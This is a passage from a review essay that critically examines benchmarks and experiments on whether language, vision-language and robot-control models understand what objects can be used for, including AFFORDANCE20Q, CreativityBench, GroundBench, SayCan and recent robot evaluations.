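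| Player | Games won (%) | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| People | 64.2 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.9 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.4 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.3 | 16.9 |
| GPT-5 | 35.5 | 14.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27.4 | 15.1 |
| Fixed list of questions | 24.8 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 22.8 | 16.9 |
| Nemotron 9B | 14.9 | 8.6 |
| Random guessing | 12.5 | – |

The fixed list is a program that asks the same 20 questions in every game, then favors the affordances whose representative objects best fit the answers. Most of the smaller models did about as well as this program, and Nemotron 9B did hardly better than guessing.

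The researchers then took 295 of the games, named the object, and asked the models to choose among the same eight affordances without any questions. Scores ranged from 54.6 to 75.6 percent, far above the same models' scores in those games when the name was hidden.

Models that mainly recall uses would show such a drop, but the two versions differ in more than the name. A model that reads "knife" learns at once that the object is hard, sharp, thin and about as long as a hand. In the game, it has to come up with a separate question to find out each of these facts, and the Oracle's answers are sometimes wrong. A model that always reasoned from properties would therefore also do better in the named version, because it could infer the properties from the name. The researchers don't report how people do when they hear the name, but people would surely improve too.

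The models' results on different kinds of affordance are more suggestive. On average, the 15 models won 55.2 percent of the games in which the answer was that the object conducts heat, and 51.4 percent of those in which it lets light through. One property, such as being made of metal or being transparent, is often enough to settle these games. The models won only 3.8 percent of the games about sinking in water, 4.9 percent of those about catching fire and 7.2 percent of those about floating. Jiang and colleagues explain that sinking depends on several properties together, including the material and whether the object is hollow.

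That explains low scores, but not scores well below the 12.5 percent that random guessing would give. Unless many of these games ended without a valid guess, the models must have tended to choose other items on the list. One possible reason is that people seldom describe objects as things that sink or catch fire, because they rarely want objects to do either. If so, the models favoured conventional uses even without a name. The rules may also have made these games harder, since weight isn't one of the four kinds of property that players can ask about.

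### Whether models guessed the object first

Hiding an object's name would achieve little if the models could infer it from the object's properties. A model told that an object is thin, sharp and made of metal might identify it as a knife and then use the fact that knives cut. Jiang and colleagues checked for this in four models by showing each one the questions and answers from 200 games it had won and asking it to name the object. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 8.5 percent of the time, GPT-5 9.2 percent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 5.5 percent and Qwen3-14B 3.5 percent.

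So the models seldom identified the exact object, but a model that mistakes a knife for scissors can still win by recalling that scissors cut. A better check would count how often the object the model named, right or wrong, has the winning affordance. If the wrong guesses nearly always had it, recalling the uses of a similar object would remain a good explanation.

One of the comparison programs plays by such matching alone. It isn't given the answer, but it has the table of representative objects and always picks the question expected to reduce its uncertainty most. It won 51.2 percent of the games, in 4.6 turns on average, which is better than any of the models. The program only checks which familiar objects the hidden one resembles and has no information about why a pointed object can pierce. Winning about half the games therefore doesn't require working out a use from properties, at least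 for a player that picks good questions.

#### Thirty games with altered objects

In another check, the researchers rewrote the properties of the hidden objects in 30 games. For example, they made a bladed tool soft and flexible. The change made one of the former distractors correct, while the typical use stayed on the list as a wrong answer. These are the results in percent:

| | Won, original | Won, altered | Chose the typical use, altered |
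|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.3 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 | 43.3 | 30.0 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.7 | 30.0 | 16.7 |

The four models together won 48 of the 120 altered games, compared with the 15 expected from guessing. They evidently chose an affordance that fitted the answers they had received, even though hardly any real object matches those answers. This suggests that models can infer an object's uses from its properties, not only look them up by name.

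The last column shows that the models chose the typical use in seven of the 72 altered games they lost. Random picks among the seven wrong answers would have produced it about ten times, so the models showed no sign of favouring it. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models had little reason to favour the typical use when nobody had told them that the object was a knife. A harder test would be to tell a model that it has a knife with a soft rubber blade and see whether it still answers "cut".

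The altered games don't rule out word association either. "Soft" and "flexible" appear near "fold" and "bend" in ordinary text, so a model could choose "fold flat" for a soft, flexible object because the words go together. Hiding the object's name doesn't prevent this similarity transfer, because it comes from the words of the description.

### Asking good questions and knowing what objects can do

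A low score in this game could mean that a model doesn't know which properties make a thing float or pierce, or that it asks poor questions. Jiang and colleagues measured information gain turn by turn and found that the models' questions were useful for about the first five turns. After that, the gain fell towards zero, although the models often asked ten more questions. The researchers conclude that models can't come up with questions that separate the last few candidates.

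The measure may exaggerate this. It starts with 80 representative objects, and if each answer rules out half of those remaining, only two or three are left after five turns. Later questions might still help the player identify the hidden object, but the measure wouldn't show it. The volunteers had similar trouble, though. Around the tenth turn, they tended to guess among two or three remaining candidates, and some said they couldn't think of a question to tell them apart.

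Other research suggests that asking questions and using the answers are partly separate skills. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave different models the same finished game of ordinary Twenty Questions. Some named the object more reliably than others, so the models differed in how well they used the answers. In a set of logic puzzles, by contrast, models succeeded when the researchers supplied the missing facts, so their failures came from not asking for the right ones. *GuessingGame* (2025) reports that weaker models can match or even beat stronger ones if the prompt leads them to ask better questions.

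There is evidence that GPT-5 asks good questions when physical knowledge doesn't matter. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) had people and models play a version of Battleship in which players can ask yes-or-no questions about where the ships are. GPT-5 did at least as well as the average person. GPT-4o did worse, and 14.6 percent of its questions could not have given it any new information. When the researchers helped GPT-4o choose more informative questions, its shots hardly became more accurate.

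If GPT-5 can question as well as people in Battleship but scores 29 points below them in *AFFORDANCE20Q*, a general weakness at asking questions probably doesn't fully explain the gap. GPT-5 may have learned less than people about which properties matter for which uses. That would also make its questions worse, because a player needs some idea of what piercing and scraping each require to ask a question that distinguishes them.

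But the rules of the game may also have lowered GPT-5's score. The researchers limited each of the player's turns to 512 tokens. Models like GPT-5 reason at length before they answer, and if that reasoning counted towards the limit, they had few tokens for it. A player also lost the game if the Checker rejected three of its questions in a row, and GPT-5 mini lost 36.4 percent of its games this way. It won 35.8 percent of the remaining games, compared with 22.8 percent of all its games. Most other models lost far fewer games this way, so these losses don't explain the gap between models and people.

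#### What a fairer test would look like

A fairer test would give the model each object's properties instead of making it ask about them. Each object in the collection already has a list of properties that people have checked. Researchers could show a model this list without the object's name, offer the same eight affordances, and set no limit on how long it reasons. People should take the same test. If models did about as well as people, their trouble in the game was mostly with asking questions. If they did much worse, they have probably not learned enough about how properties make uses possible.

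The test should also include pairs of objects that differ in one decisive property, such as a disc that just fits the slot of a screw and one that is slightly too thick. Researchers could also have a simple word-vector program answer the same questions by choosing the affordance whose name is closest to the words in the description. Questions that this program gets right provide little evidence about whether a model reasons from properties.

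Finally, some versions should give a name that conflicts with the properties, such as a coin made of chocolate or a hammer made of sponge. If the model still follows the properties, recall is a poor explanation for its answers.

### Giving models the rules

Jiang and colleagues also tried to supply the knowledge the models might lack. Their method, KB-Anchored Rule Induction (KARI), uses a language model to write a rule for each affordance from examples in existing databases of everyday knowledge. Under the rule for piercing, an object can pierce if some part of it is pointed, thin and rigid; tapered and made of metal; or long, cylindrical and made of metal.

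The model writes each rule over three rounds. In the first, it drafts a rule from the materials and parts of a group of objects that share a use, such as piercing. In each of the next two, it checks the rule against a new group of objects with the same use and adds an alternative for those that the rule misses. A separate step keeps the vocabulary consistent, so that "cylinder" can't appear as a material. This process produced 2,223 rules. The model never checks that a rule excludes objects that lack the use, which may be why the third alternative for piercing would also include a curtain rod.

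During a game, the player's instructions included the rules that matched affordances on its list. All eight of the smallest open models (8 to 14 billion parameters) improved, by 4 to 15 points. Most of the stronger models got worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 45.9 to 40.0 percent and GPT-5 from 35.5 to 32.4 percent.

The likely reason is that only some affordances had a rule. Scores rose by an average of 17.7 points when the correct affordance had a rule and fell by 25.0 when it didn't. When their instructions included rules, models chose an affordance that had one about 85 percent of the time, although only about half the items on the list did.

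Part of the improvement may therefore not come from the content of the rules. A player guessing at random among only the affordances with rules would win about one game in four when the correct one had a rule, instead of one in eight, and would never win when it didn't. The improvement was also largest, at over 30 points, when only one distractor had a rule, which left two affordances to choose between. With five such distractors, it was 11.8 points for open models and 7.5 for closed ones. Ignoring affordances without rules would raise a guesser's score by only about 4 points here, so the content of the rules probably did help somewhat. To that extent, the smaller models either lacked the link between properties and piercing or failed to use it unprompted.

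### Finding the part that does the work

*CreativityBench*, by Qian and colleagues, gives the model a list of every object in a room and a description of all the parts, so the model doesn't need to ask questions. The model must then choose which part of which object would solve a problem. It can still see the objects' names, but most of the uses are unconventional, such as opening a sealed box with the tip of a key.

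The test is built on a database that GPT-5.2 wrote, which covers 3,816 household objects and contains about 26,000 parts and 157,000 affordances. For each object, it lists the parts, the properties of each part, and what these properties make possible (the affordances). Some properties, such as shape and rigidity, are fixed, and others can change. For example, an empty vacuum cleaner bag can store things, while a full one can serve as a cushion.

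Each affordance is an action with three sets of conditions. The first is what someone must do to the object beforehand, such as breaking a glass to get a sharp edge. The second is what the surroundings must include, such as a light source when using glass to focus light. The third is what the affected thing must be like, such as being softer than glass when someone uses glass to cut it.

The researchers generated about 14,000 tasks by picking an affordance from the database and having GPT-5.2 write a story in which that affordance was the best solution. A language model then compared the intended part with the other parts of the same object and with the other objects in the room. If something else seemed better, the researchers dropped the task or left out the competing object.

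These are some of the results. The last column, the second divided by the first, shows how often a player who found the right object also found the right part.

| | Right object (%) | Right object and part (%) | Right part, given the object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5 | 25.9 | 41 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 24.8 | 40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8 | 18.8 | 36 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1 | 18.2 | 35 |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.6 | 16.9 | 35 |
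| GPT-5 nano | 57.2 | 11.9 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.5 | 16.7 | 47 |
| Average of ten models | 51.5 | 19.1 | 37 |
| People | 45.0 | 14.6 | 32 |

The average falls from 51.5 to 19.1 percent, a relative drop of 63 percent. Qian and colleagues take this as a sign that models can identify which object might be useful but not which part makes it useful, or by what physical mechanism. The drop only concerns the part, and a language model rated the explanations of the mechanism separately.

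The bottom row is a serious problem for this reading. Ten people with a background in science or engineering tried 100 of the tasks, and their score fell by 68 percent. Qian and colleagues explain that people find it exhausting to keep track of dozens of parts from written descriptions. That is probably true, but it means the drop can't show that models lack something people have. Some drop is also inevitable because the objects have about seven parts on average, so someone who found the right object and then guessed the part would be right roughly 15 percent of the time. The models' 37 percent is fairly good by comparison.

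#### Whether the answer key is right

Some answers scored as wrong may be reasonable, because a language model, GPT-5.2, wrote both the tasks and the answer key. When GPT-5.2 was tested on these tasks, it chose the intended object and part only 18.2 percent of the time, slightly less often than the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Writing a story around a known solution may be easier than finding the solution in the story, but GPT-5.2 would probably have found the intended solutions more often if they were clearly the best ones.

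The ratings of GPT-5.2's answers also suggest that many of the answers counted as wrong may have been good ideas. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, rated the feasibility of each proposed action from 1 to 5. The average was 4.39 when GPT-5.2 had chosen the intended object and part, and 4.30 when it had chosen a different object. For how well the action fitted the physical properties of the chosen part, answers with a different object scored higher, at 4.39 against 3.87.

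The same judge strongly preferred the intended solution when it compared the two directly, but the researchers had shown it the database's argument for that solution and no argument for the other. The people who reviewed the intended solutions were less impressed, rating their persuasiveness 3.58 out of 5 on average.

Smaller models made real mistakes. When Qwen3-4B chose the wrong object, its answers averaged only 1.87 for feasibility. Across all the models, the judge attributed most failures to physical impossibility, usually because the object's shape or material didn't suit the job or the answer relied on a feature the object didn't have.

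#### Size, rare uses and step-by-step reasoning

Larger models did better, but the gains shrank. In the Qwen3 family, the share of fully correct answers rose from 18.8 percent at 4 billion parameters to 24.8 percent at 14 billion, but only to 25.9 percent at 32 billion. Qian and colleagues conclude that making models larger will not be enough. But scores would also level off if a quarter to a third of the tasks had one clear answer and the rest had several good ones, because even a perfect reasoner would then often give a different answer from the answer key.

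The models did worse on rare uses, both those with few similar affordances in the database and those that GPT-5.2 had rated as unnatural. This is expected if the models rely on recall or similarity transfer, because people write less about rare uses. Human scores depended less on how common the use was, although 100 tasks is a small sample for this comparison. The answer key is also most doubtful for unnatural uses, because another object is more likely to work just as well.

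Telling the models to reason step by step from the task to the properties and then to the uses changed scores by only −1.2 to +3.9 percentage points. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026), which extends the test to images, similarly found that listing parts and properties doesn't ensure that a model's solution depends on them.

The effect was much larger in a version where models saw an object's description only if they requested it. On the sample of tasks used for this comparison, GPT-5.2's score fell from 14.2 to 8.3 percent, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 24.9 to 7.0 percent. Most models requested only a few descriptions before answering, and when GPT-5.2 chose the wrong object, it usually had not looked at the description of the right one. This is further evidence that *AFFORDANCE20Q*, which also requires models to seek out facts, underestimates how well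 they can use facts they already have.

In the same experiment, GPT-5.2 had read the object's description in only 29.8 percent of the cases where it chose both the right object and the right part. In the other cases, it must have relied on what it already knew about objects with that name. It may have recalled the use, but since most of the uses were unconventional, it may instead have recalled the object's parts and their properties and worked out the use from them. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations with a test that gives names, and neither *AFFORDANCE20Q* nor *CreativityBench* gives a model a full list of properties without a name. Researchers could create such a test by replacing the names in the existing descriptions, for example "key" with "object 3" and "tip" with "part B".

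#### Newer models

By the end of 2026, better models were available than any in these tests. *AFFORDANCE20Q* included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and *CreativityBench* included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither included Anthropic's Claude models, and no one seems to have published results for newer models on either test. The closest evidence comes from a test with images, *Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge* (2026), which showed eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, things like drawers and buttons. It attributes their errors mainly to picking the wrong part rather than to not knowing what to do with it.

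## What images add, and whether answers fit the body and the situation

A photograph of a coin next to a screw can show details that text leaves out, such as how thin the coin's edge is compared with the slot. But a model may just recognize the coin and recall its uses, so a correct answer doesn't establish whether it used the edge's thickness.

A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input. Typically, one network turns the image into a series of vectors, each mostly about one small patch. The system converts these into the kind of vectors that a language model uses for words and feeds them in along with the question. The language model can then use the image to answer, but sometimes what it learned from text is enough.

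Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tested how much such models depend on what is in the image. They took photographs that contained a particular object, used an AI model to replace it with something unrelated, and asked whether the original object was there. The right answer was always no, but six open models answered yes for 27 to 63 percent of the photographs. The models did use the images, since their accuracy fell to about chance without them. They probably relied on the rest of the scene, as a person might assume that a photograph of a baseball game includes a glove. A model that does this could suggest using a screwdriver when shown a workbench that doesn't have one.

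### Where a part is and what it is called

*GroundBench* (Sattigeri, 2026) tests affordances more directly, using computer-generated images of objects with moving parts, such as washing machines and printers. The model has to pick an action for one part, such as pushing or pulling it. In a companion evaluation, eight models did no better than always giving the same answer when the question didn't name the part. Naming it raised their accuracy by 32 to 63 percentage points. This might be because models know what to do with a part and mainly have trouble finding it, as *Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge* concluded about errors of this kind, or because the part's name gives away the answer.

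To separate these explanations, Sattigeri asked three OpenAI models about 19 objects under six conditions. In the first two, the model received the image alone or the image with the object's name. The next two added either the coordinates of the part or the part's name. The fifth gave both, and the sixth also gave the type of joint and the axis along which the part moves. Always answering with the most common action would be right for 10 of the 19 objects, a score of 0.53.

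The table shows the share of correct actions. The last column is from a control in which GPT-5 received the same text without the image, and it covers four of the conditions.

| Information besides the image | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | GPT-5, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.26 | – |
| Object's name | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.42 | – |
| Object's name, part's location | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
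| Object's name, part's name | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| All of these | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| All of these, and how the part moves | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

All three models scored above 0.53 when they had the part's name but not its location, and none did when they had the location but not the name. Across these 19 objects, each name, such as "hinge door" or "slider button", always went with the same action, so a model could answer by recalling which action goes with which name. GPT-5 could evidently do this without the image, because it scored 0.89 from the names alone and only 0.68 when it also had the image.

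GPT-4o mini did not fit this pattern as well. When it had both the name and location of the part, removing the image reduced its correct answers from 16 to 9, so it seems to have made some use of the image. But Sattigeri asked each question only once, so some of these changes may be due to chance. For GPT-5, the difference between having the part's name and having its location was only three objects.

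The location-only condition may also have been harder than it seems. The models repeated the coordinates almost exactly, which shows that they could copy numbers but not that they examined the right spot. A person given four numbers instead of being shown the part would probably have trouble too. In addition, 12 of the 19 locations were approximate. Drawing an arrow on the image would better test whether a model can work out an action from how a part looks.

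The first two rows are hard to interpret because the question didn't mention a goal. A washing machine has a door to pull and buttons to push, and a model that chose to pull the door got no credit if the intended part was a button.

Information about how the part moves, such as the axis it slides along, lowered all three scores, and Sattigeri doesn't explain why. The part's name already determined the action here, so the extra information could hardly help even a model that reasons from physical properties.

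In another test, Sattigeri kept the image and asked about a different part of the same object, one that requires a different action. A model that gave each object's usual action would have repeated its earlier answer, but no model did so in more than 8 percent of the 74 pairs. GPT-4o mini chose the new part's action in 66 percent of pairs, GPT-5 mini in 84 percent and GPT-5 in 86 percent. However, the question named the new part, so the name alone may again have been enough to choose the action. GPT-5 also got all nine pairs wrong in which the action changed from pushing to lifting straight up, giving the old action in five. But it hardly ever chose lifting anywhere in the study, so these errors may just reflect a bias against that answer.

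The samples are small and much stronger models now exist, so the exact scores matter less than the control without images. That control shows that a model can do well on a test with images by using only the text.

### What image models learn about shape

Some models learn from images without captions, so they can't rely on what people write. In *Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models*, Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026) compared one family of such models, DINO, with several other models, including CLIP, which learns by matching images with captions, and Flux, which generates images from descriptions.

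The researchers trained a linear probe on each of several models' internal vectors to mark which parts of an object suit each of seven affordances. They scored each probe by dividing the overlap between the region it marked and the correct region by the area the two covered together. Models that other tests had found to contain more information about three-dimensional shape generally did better. Adding estimates of depth and the direction each surface faces improved CLIP's results considerably but DINOv2's only a little, presumably because DINOv2 already had this information.

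They also tested whether DINO's vectors represent a mug handle as a shape or as part of a mug. When the image contained only ring-like shapes, the handle's vector was similar to those of all the rings, whatever their color or material. When the image showed the complete objects, the handle's vector was much less similar to those of rings that weren't part of a cup. So the model had learned something about the shape itself, but information about what the object was could override it. This is a little like functional fixedness, although the model wasn't solving a problem.

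As Flux generates an image, its *attention* weights determine how strongly each word influences each region. When the researchers told a version of Flux to add a hand holding a knife, the weights for "hold" were concentrated where a hand would touch the knife. They stayed in sensible places even when the model failed to draw the hand. The researchers then combined these weights with DINO's information about parts, without training on any affordance labels, and located usable parts about as well as methods that learn from pictures of people using things.

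Zhang and colleagues conclude that shape and interaction are the building blocks of affordance understanding in these models. They have evidence that both help locate the right part of an object once the verb is supplied. But Flux presumably learned where hands go from pictures of people holding knives in the normal way, so its contribution may mostly reflect conventional use. The experiment also doesn't test whether the combined system could discover that a knife can turn a screw.

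So image models can learn about the shapes of parts, but we don't know how much vision-language models rely on this knowledge when they answer questions about what objects can be used for. Pictures helped one model somewhat in *TEXT2AFFORD*, and GPT-4o chose substitute tools about as well from photographs as from names. But a model that recognizes the object in a photograph effectively has its name, so photographs of unfamiliar objects would be more informative.

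### An upside-down chair

A person can sit on an upright chair but not on an upside-down one. Turning a chair over also gives it new uses, such as hanging hats on its legs. A model that has learned only that chairs are for sitting would miss both changes.

In *Large Language Models Are Challenged by Habitat-Centered Reasoning* (2024), Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy tested 11 text-only models and five that also took images. They wrote 94 questions about what objects can do, such as whether a solid block or a cardboard box can contain something, and 116 about how objects are placed, such as which way a knife's handle points when the knife is in a glass. Two people answered all 210 questions and agreed every time.

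The best model got 77 percent of the questions about uses right, where guessing would give 32 percent. On the questions about placement, the best score was 57 percent and guessing would give 48. With 116 questions, the standard error of a guesser's score is

√(0.48 × 0.52 / 116) ≈ 0.046

If 16 models guessed at random, the best one would be expected to score about 1.8 standard errors above the average, or roughly 56 percent. The results are therefore almost no evidence that even the best of these models could reason about placement.

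Images didn't solve the problem. Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy showed BLIP, an early vision-language model, two photographs of upside-down chairs and asked which way the legs pointed. BLIP linked the word "downward" to the legs in both. They explain that people often write that chairs are for sitting but rarely mention that the chair has to be upright, and that most photographs show objects in their normal position. Reporting bias therefore affects photographs as well as text.

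These models are now more than two years old, so their scores are little evidence of how current models perform. Many of the placement questions also don't ask about uses, so a model could get the knife handle wrong and still answer correctly that nobody can sit on an upturned chair.

### Chefs, guards and wheelchair users

Researchers can also keep the scene the same and change the person. In *Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models*, Farzulla (2026) told models to view photographs as a particular kind of person, such as a chef, a security professional or a wheelchair user, and to list objects and their uses. In an earlier version of the study, the lists for different roles hardly overlapped, and Farzulla took this as a measure of how much affordances depend on context.

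The 2026 revision withdraws that interpretation. Of 3,213 readable answers from the main model, 363 were empty lists, mostly from the chef prompt. The program counted an empty list as sharing no words with any other list, which affected 22 percent of the comparisons. The prompts also asked for different things depending on the role, so the lists would have differed even if the model had ignored the role.

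Farzulla then ran a better-controlled experiment with 48 new photographs and four roles: an ordinary adult, a chef, a security professional and a wheelchair user. Every role got the same task of naming three visible objects and giving a use for each. Farzulla asked each question in two wordings and ran each wording twice with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices a model makes as it writes.

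The table shows the average distance between answers, measured as one minus the cosine between their vectors. Answers about different photographs were about 0.86 apart.

| | Different role | Different wording | Different seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.315 | 0.300 | 0.295 |
| LLaVA 13B | 0.284 | 0.311 | 0.341 |

Changing the role altered Qwen's answers about as much as rephrasing the question did. It altered LLaVA's answers less than rephrasing the question or rerunning it with another seed did. The comparison with seeds may slightly understate the role's effect, because answers in different roles shared a seed and so may have shared some random choices. Still, the experiment gives no support to the claim that these models' answers depend heavily on the role.

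This doesn't show that the models are bad at affordances. If affordances don't depend on what a person wants, as Gibson held, a model should give mostly the same uses for a chef and a guard. Of the four roles, only the wheelchair user differs in what they can physically do, and the task allowed ordinary uses for every role. A test of whether answers fit the body would have to ask about something that depends on the body, such as whether the person could go up a flight of stairs. Both models are also small, and Farzulla did not have anyone check whether the uses the models listed would work.

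### Robots that can only scoop or push

Robots provide a clearer test, because designers can give them bodies unlike any person's. Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez (2026), in *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies*, described six robots to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Each robot was a cylinder about half a meter tall that could move around and do one other thing, such as scoop, push, lift or cut. One, for example, could scoop up objects under a kilogram and no wider than 30 centimeters. The models saw frames from a collection of videos, some filmed by real robots and some generated by AI, and had to list the objects that each robot could act on. People labeled the 100 different objects in the collection.

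The researchers scored the lists with F1, as Forbes and colleagues did:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrong + missed)

If a robot can push ten objects and a model lists four of them and nothing else, F1 is 8 / (8 + 0 + 6) ≈ 0.57. A model that leaves out many correct objects can therefore get a mediocre score even if every object it lists is correct.

Gemini did best for the six robots, with an average of 0.50. The models more often left out things a robot could use than listed things it couldn't. They did better with food, litter and sports equipment than with construction materials. The researchers suggest that this is because the training data contain many images of people handling food and balls.

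For comparison, the researchers described a humanoid robot with the same abilities as a person. Claude scored 0.53, GPT-5 0.51 and Gemini 0.36. These scores are low partly because only pushing, picking up and lifting counted. The models often proposed other actions a humanoid could do, such as throwing a tennis ball or squeezing a stuffed animal, and left out those that counted. They seldom proposed such actions for the special-purpose robots, so they adjusted to the body to some extent, although the word "push" in the description of the pushing robot helped.

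Two kinds of error look more serious. The lifting robot could lift an object only if it could get underneath, but GPT-5 and Claude listed things lying on the ground. The researchers regard this as a failure of spatial reasoning, and it probably is, since a robot half a meter tall can't get under a ball on the floor. But the lifting labels cover only one object, which appears 11 times. The cutting robot could cut paper, plastic or wood, and the models also listed golf balls, screwdrivers and paint pots as things it could cut. Jess Jones and colleagues suggest that the models may not understand materials. I doubt these examples show that, because golf balls usually have a plastic cover, screwdrivers often have plastic handles and some paint pots are made entirely of plastic.

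### Choosing a step that is both useful and possible

A robot has to consider both what would help and what it can do. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) proposed an influential way to combine the two, called SayCan. If someone tells a language model about a spilled drink, it may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use if the robot can't operate one or the kitchen doesn't have one.

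SayCan starts with a fixed list of skills that the robot has learned, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". The language model gives each description a probability as the next step in carrying out the instruction. A second network, the *value function*, looks at the camera image and estimates the probability that the robot would succeed if it tried the skill now. The system multiplies the two:

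score = p(description | instruction) × p(success | current situation, skill)

Suppose someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" and the robot can see an apple but no sponge. With invented numbers, three of the skills might score as follows:

| Skill | Useful next step | Would succeed now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
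| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

If the robot used only the language model's scores, it would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there. The value function's scores don't favor the sponge over the apple. The product of the two scores is highest for finding a sponge, so the system adds that step to the text and scores every skill again. With a sponge now in view, picking it up might score 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48, the highest of the new scores. The system repeats this process until "done" scores highest.

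The value function learns from trial and error, mostly in a simulator. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so a skill's expected reward equals its probability of success. This probability is close to Gibson's idea of an affordance because it depends on the robot's gripper and on where things are at that moment.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 tasks in a real kitchen and report that adding the value functions nearly doubled performance. This doesn't show that the language model had learned what the robot could do, since another network supplied that information. It also isn't strong evidence that the language model hadn't learned this, because it received no images of the kitchen and so couldn't determine whether there was a sponge in it.

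SayCan also can't find a new use for an object unless that use is a combination of skills on its list. If the list doesn't include turning a screw with a coin, the robot will never try it, even if it would work well.

### Robots in 2026

Many newer systems use a *vision-language-action model*, which takes images and an instruction and produces the robot's movements, so it doesn't need a fixed list of skills. Some predict affordances first. *AffordanceVLA* (Yu, You and colleagues, 2026) predicts which object to use, where to touch it, and its 3D shape and position, then uses these predictions to produce the movements. It outperformed the model it builds on by 1.5 percent on one simulated benchmark, LIBERO, and by 38.2 percent on another, LIBERO-Plus. But it also trained on 8.8 million extra examples about objects and where to touch them, so the improvement may come partly from the data.

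*VLAff* (Kawaharazuka and Okada, 2026) takes the predictions from videos of people instead. Its model learns where people touch an object, how they grip it and how their hands move afterward, and a program converts this into robot movements. The paper describes such affordances as independent of the body, but in Gibson's sense they can't be, since a human grip on a mug may be impossible for a robot with two fingers. The method works only when the conversion finds a movement the robot can make.

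Google DeepMind released its newest model of this kind in November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, with 96 percent success. Google did not disclose the number of attempts, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, which also reports that another model tracked the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

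The results on other tasks were more uneven. Another Chinese report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), says that, compared with an earlier model, success rose from 0 to 93 percent at closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29 to 75 percent at taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and from 0 to 52 percent at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush. Any chatbot can explain what a brush and dustpan are for, so explaining their use is evidently easier than sweeping with them.

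#### General language models as robot controllers

General-purpose language models can now control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. A model practices each task five times and may keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then gets ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

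Yiu and colleagues contrasted models that copy what people write with children who try things and learn from the results. In this test, the model also tries things, but it can keep what it learns only as text or code. If its notes help it in a new room, text can carry at least some of what is learned by acting with a body, though the model had to act before it could write the notes.

*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot systems, ranks two general language models above every system designed for robots. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent in three months. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

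RoboColiseum, a slightly earlier comparison in simulation, had a different result. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four general models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, did better than specialized robot systems at following instructions and spatial understanding, but all four did worse than a specialized system at manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. The two rankings cover different tasks, and Playground's includes newer models.

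One failure in RoboColiseum resembles the errors with parts in still images. A model recognized a pot but gripped it so awkwardly that it couldn't lift it. When the researchers added an instruction to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. The model could evidently find the handles and control the arms well enough, so it either lacked the connection between lifting and the handles or had it and didn't use it. Models also repeatedly had trouble placing the hand when the researchers left out the description of the gripper's shape, so they apparently used that description to adapt to the robot's body.

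### What a successful action shows

To turn a screw with a coin, a robot has to get many details right that the sentence "use a coin" leaves out, such as where to grip the coin and how hard to press it into the slot. Researchers can score the attempt by checking whether the screw turns, so they don't need an answer key that people might dispute. The result applies to the robot's own body, not an ordinary adult's.

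However, a robot can succeed without having worked out how to use an object. The robot at Mercedes-Benz did one job with one kind of part, and a system can be trained to do such a job without knowing more generally what brackets can be used for. None of the tasks reported here clearly requires an unconventional use. For example, a robot that sweeps with a brush has shown more skill than a chatbot that recommends one for sweeping, but sweeping is what the brush was made for.

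Failure is also hard to interpret, because a model may choose the right action but be unable to carry it out. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. The models' knowledge of objects was the same in both cases, so their failures at joint control don't show that they lacked it.

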